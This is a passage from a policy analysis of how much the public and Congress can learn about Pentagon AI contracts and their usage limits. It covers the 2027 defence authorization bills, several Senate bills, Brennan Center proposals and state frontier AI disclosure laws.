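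| Warren-Schmitt competition bill | Proposed | A standard rule on government data | Contracting officers | Limits on use |
| Brennan Center recommendations | Proposed | Summaries of important systems and links to purchase records | The White House and agencies | Exact contract wording |
| Standard clauses | In use for GSA contracts | Baseline terms | Contracting officers | Negotiated exceptions |
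| Voluntary publication | OpenAI, in part | Whatever the company selects | Nobody | Whatever it leaves out |
| State frontier AI laws | In force in California, due in New York and Illinois in January 2027 | Safety policies and general restrictions | State officials | Individual contracts |

### Telling Congress instead of the public

Earlier defence acts also require the Pentagon to brief the committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under the 2026 act, it must develop a common way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have far fewer users.

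In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, advocacy groups urged congressional committees to request documents about surveillance and autonomous weapons from the Pentagon and four developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the same letter, described in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026), they asked for regular reports on AI in classified systems. A committee could obtain the full contracts through such a request, including classified sections that the public might never see. Committees can issue subpoenas if the Pentagon or a company refuses.

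This works only if someone on the committee wants the documents and can understand them. Toh and Ayoub argue that Congress has little incentive to challenge the executive branch on national security and often lacks the expertise to do so. They recommend a science and technology office to help legislators. Without that help, a committee could receive OpenAI's whole "System Oversight" section and still not know whether the arrangements in it would work.

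Axios reported in April that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. That could catch a bad term before anyone depended on the model. It would also slow down awards, which the firms in Bowne's study disliked. Congress is also poorly equipped to test models itself.

### The defence authorization bill for 2027

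The most important proposals are in this year's defence bill. The House and Senate armed services committees approved their versions in June, by votes of 44 to 12 and 18 to 9 respectively, according to MeriTalk. The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with the Senate committee's text. A later text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was printed on 8 December. It appears to be the negotiated compromise and may have changed or dropped any of the provisions described here.

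The Senate version would write into law bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, or to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin's separate bill consists only of bans on three uses, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Her bill would let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances", if the system made no more errors than a human operator. The Senate committee's version has no such waiver, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

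A statute like this would make the contracts matter less. If "lawful" in OpenAI's and Google's contracts refers to the law in force when the Pentagon acts, a new ban would narrow what both contracts permit without an amendment. It would also bind suppliers that had never asked for limits. The public could read the rule, and a company could no longer lose its Pentagon work for insisting on it.

But "appropriate" human judgment would still be a vague standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in a June letter, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), that the Pentagon can also rewrite its directive without a vote in Congress. The Senate bill would solve that problem, and it is less vague than the directive because it defines "ultimate human responsibility" as including the ability to supervise the system, intervene and stop it. But the definition doesn't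 specify how long an officer must have to consider each target. The Arms Control Association also notes that the bill largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and that it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Just Security points to a bigger gap, which is that the bans don't cover most AI that could contribute to civilian deaths, such as software that helps analysts build target lists. For those uses, the Senate bill relies on testing, training, human review and an internal record of failures. Courts rarely examine the conduct of war, so the Pentagon would mostly enforce these rules on itself unless Congress intervened through hearings or funding.

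The House bill is less prescriptive. It would require a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and an update to Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that materially influences decisions about force. The update would have to include requirements on human responsibility, auditing and testing. If the Pentagon published the new directive, as it did the current one, readers would have a better standard for judging the contracts, but they would still not see the contracts themselves.

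The Senate bill's list of contents on Bill Sponsor includes sections titled "Other transaction authority reporting" and "Reporting of price increases". Judging by their titles, these sections could improve oversight of spending, but neither appears to require publishing usage restrictions.

### Other Senate bills

Senator Adam Schiff's proposed HALO Act would require detailed records of how the military chose targets and made decisions, and would protect whistleblowers, Gizmodo reported. Those records could show how people used a model, which no contract can. Much of the material would be classified, so it would be most useful to investigators.

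Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would bar nuclear launch by AI, domestic surveillance of Americans and most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The bill would also require notice to Congress about certain high-consequence systems, but the Pentagon could delay a notice if immediate disclosure might endanger national security. That exception is reasonable for an operation under way, though the Pentagon would decide when to use it.

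Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt have proposed a bill aimed mainly at competition. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) warned that the Pentagon must avoid contract terms that make it hard or expensive to change suppliers. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure* describes a rule against unauthorized use of government data, including to train commercial products, with fines and termination as possible penalties. Annual reports to the defence committees would list exemptions. Anyone could read the data rule because it would be in the Pentagon's procurement regulations. Those regulations do not normally govern other transaction agreements, so the bill would need to cover such agreements explicitly to apply to deals like the 2025 awards.

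### The Brennan Center's recommendations

Toh and Ayoub come closest to proposing regular public disclosure of military AI. They want the president to make national security agencies release unclassified summaries of high-impact systems, links to the relevant procurement records, and information about how the agencies managed the risks. They also suggest publishing unclassified summaries of the Pentagon's secret inventory of AI uses.

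This would fill a serious gap, since the Pentagon does not have to publish the inventories that civilian agencies do. A reader could connect a use to a purchase and perhaps to a developer. But those links would depend on contract records, which have gaps. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon removed some surveillance and intelligence-sharing contracts from public databases between 2024 and 2025. About half of its other transaction agreements go to groups of companies, and the members and their shares of the money are not always disclosed.

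Readers would also struggle to learn whether a supplier had kept its promises. Under ordinary procurement rules, officials regularly report on suppliers' performance. But Trope quotes government guidance that these reports cannot be released under FOIA because agencies use them to choose future suppliers.

The report's proposal on prices would help officials more than the public. It would require contractors to give the government certified cost and pricing data more often, by lowering the threshold to $750,000 and narrowing the definition of commercial products. The government could then bargain better, but the public would not automatically see the figures.

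A presidential memorandum could quickly introduce the disclosure rules, or cancel them under a later president. The administration has recently prioritized adopting AI quickly. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models.

### Standard clauses and voluntary publication

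Publishing a standard clause is probably the least risky way to disclose limits on use, because the clause reveals nothing about a particular mission or company. GSA has shown that the government can draft one publicly. The Pentagon could do the same with the "any lawful use" wording that Hegseth ordered into its AI contracts.

Intelligence agencies may also have a starting point for disclosure. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, describes a section of the 2026 defence act that has them draft model terms for AI contracts but does not require them to use those terms. Publishing the terms would show what the agencies considered reasonable, but readers would also need to know when a contract departed from them.

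Even without a rule, Google, xAI and the others could follow OpenAI and publish at least their general limits on use, if their agreements and secrecy law allow it. A company could also negotiate a clause that lets it publish every unclassified usage restriction and any later change to one. This would be easier before signing than after a dispute. But a company that had accepted weak terms would have little reason to ask for such a clause.

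### State frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, but not to publish their government contracts.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring disclosure. When developers release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, they must publish a report stating its intended uses and any restrictions that apply generally. The report would have to include a ban in the company's public usage policy, but not an exception negotiated with the Pentagon. A specially trained military model might count as a substantially modified version and need its own report, although the developer could redact information to protect national security or trade secrets. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Pentagon could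 probably override it by adding a secrecy term.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require published safety frameworks and prompt reports of serious incidents. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor might find that a company had ignored its safety policy when it supplied a model to a government. But neither law appears to give the auditor or anyone else a right to publish the terms of the company's contract with the government.
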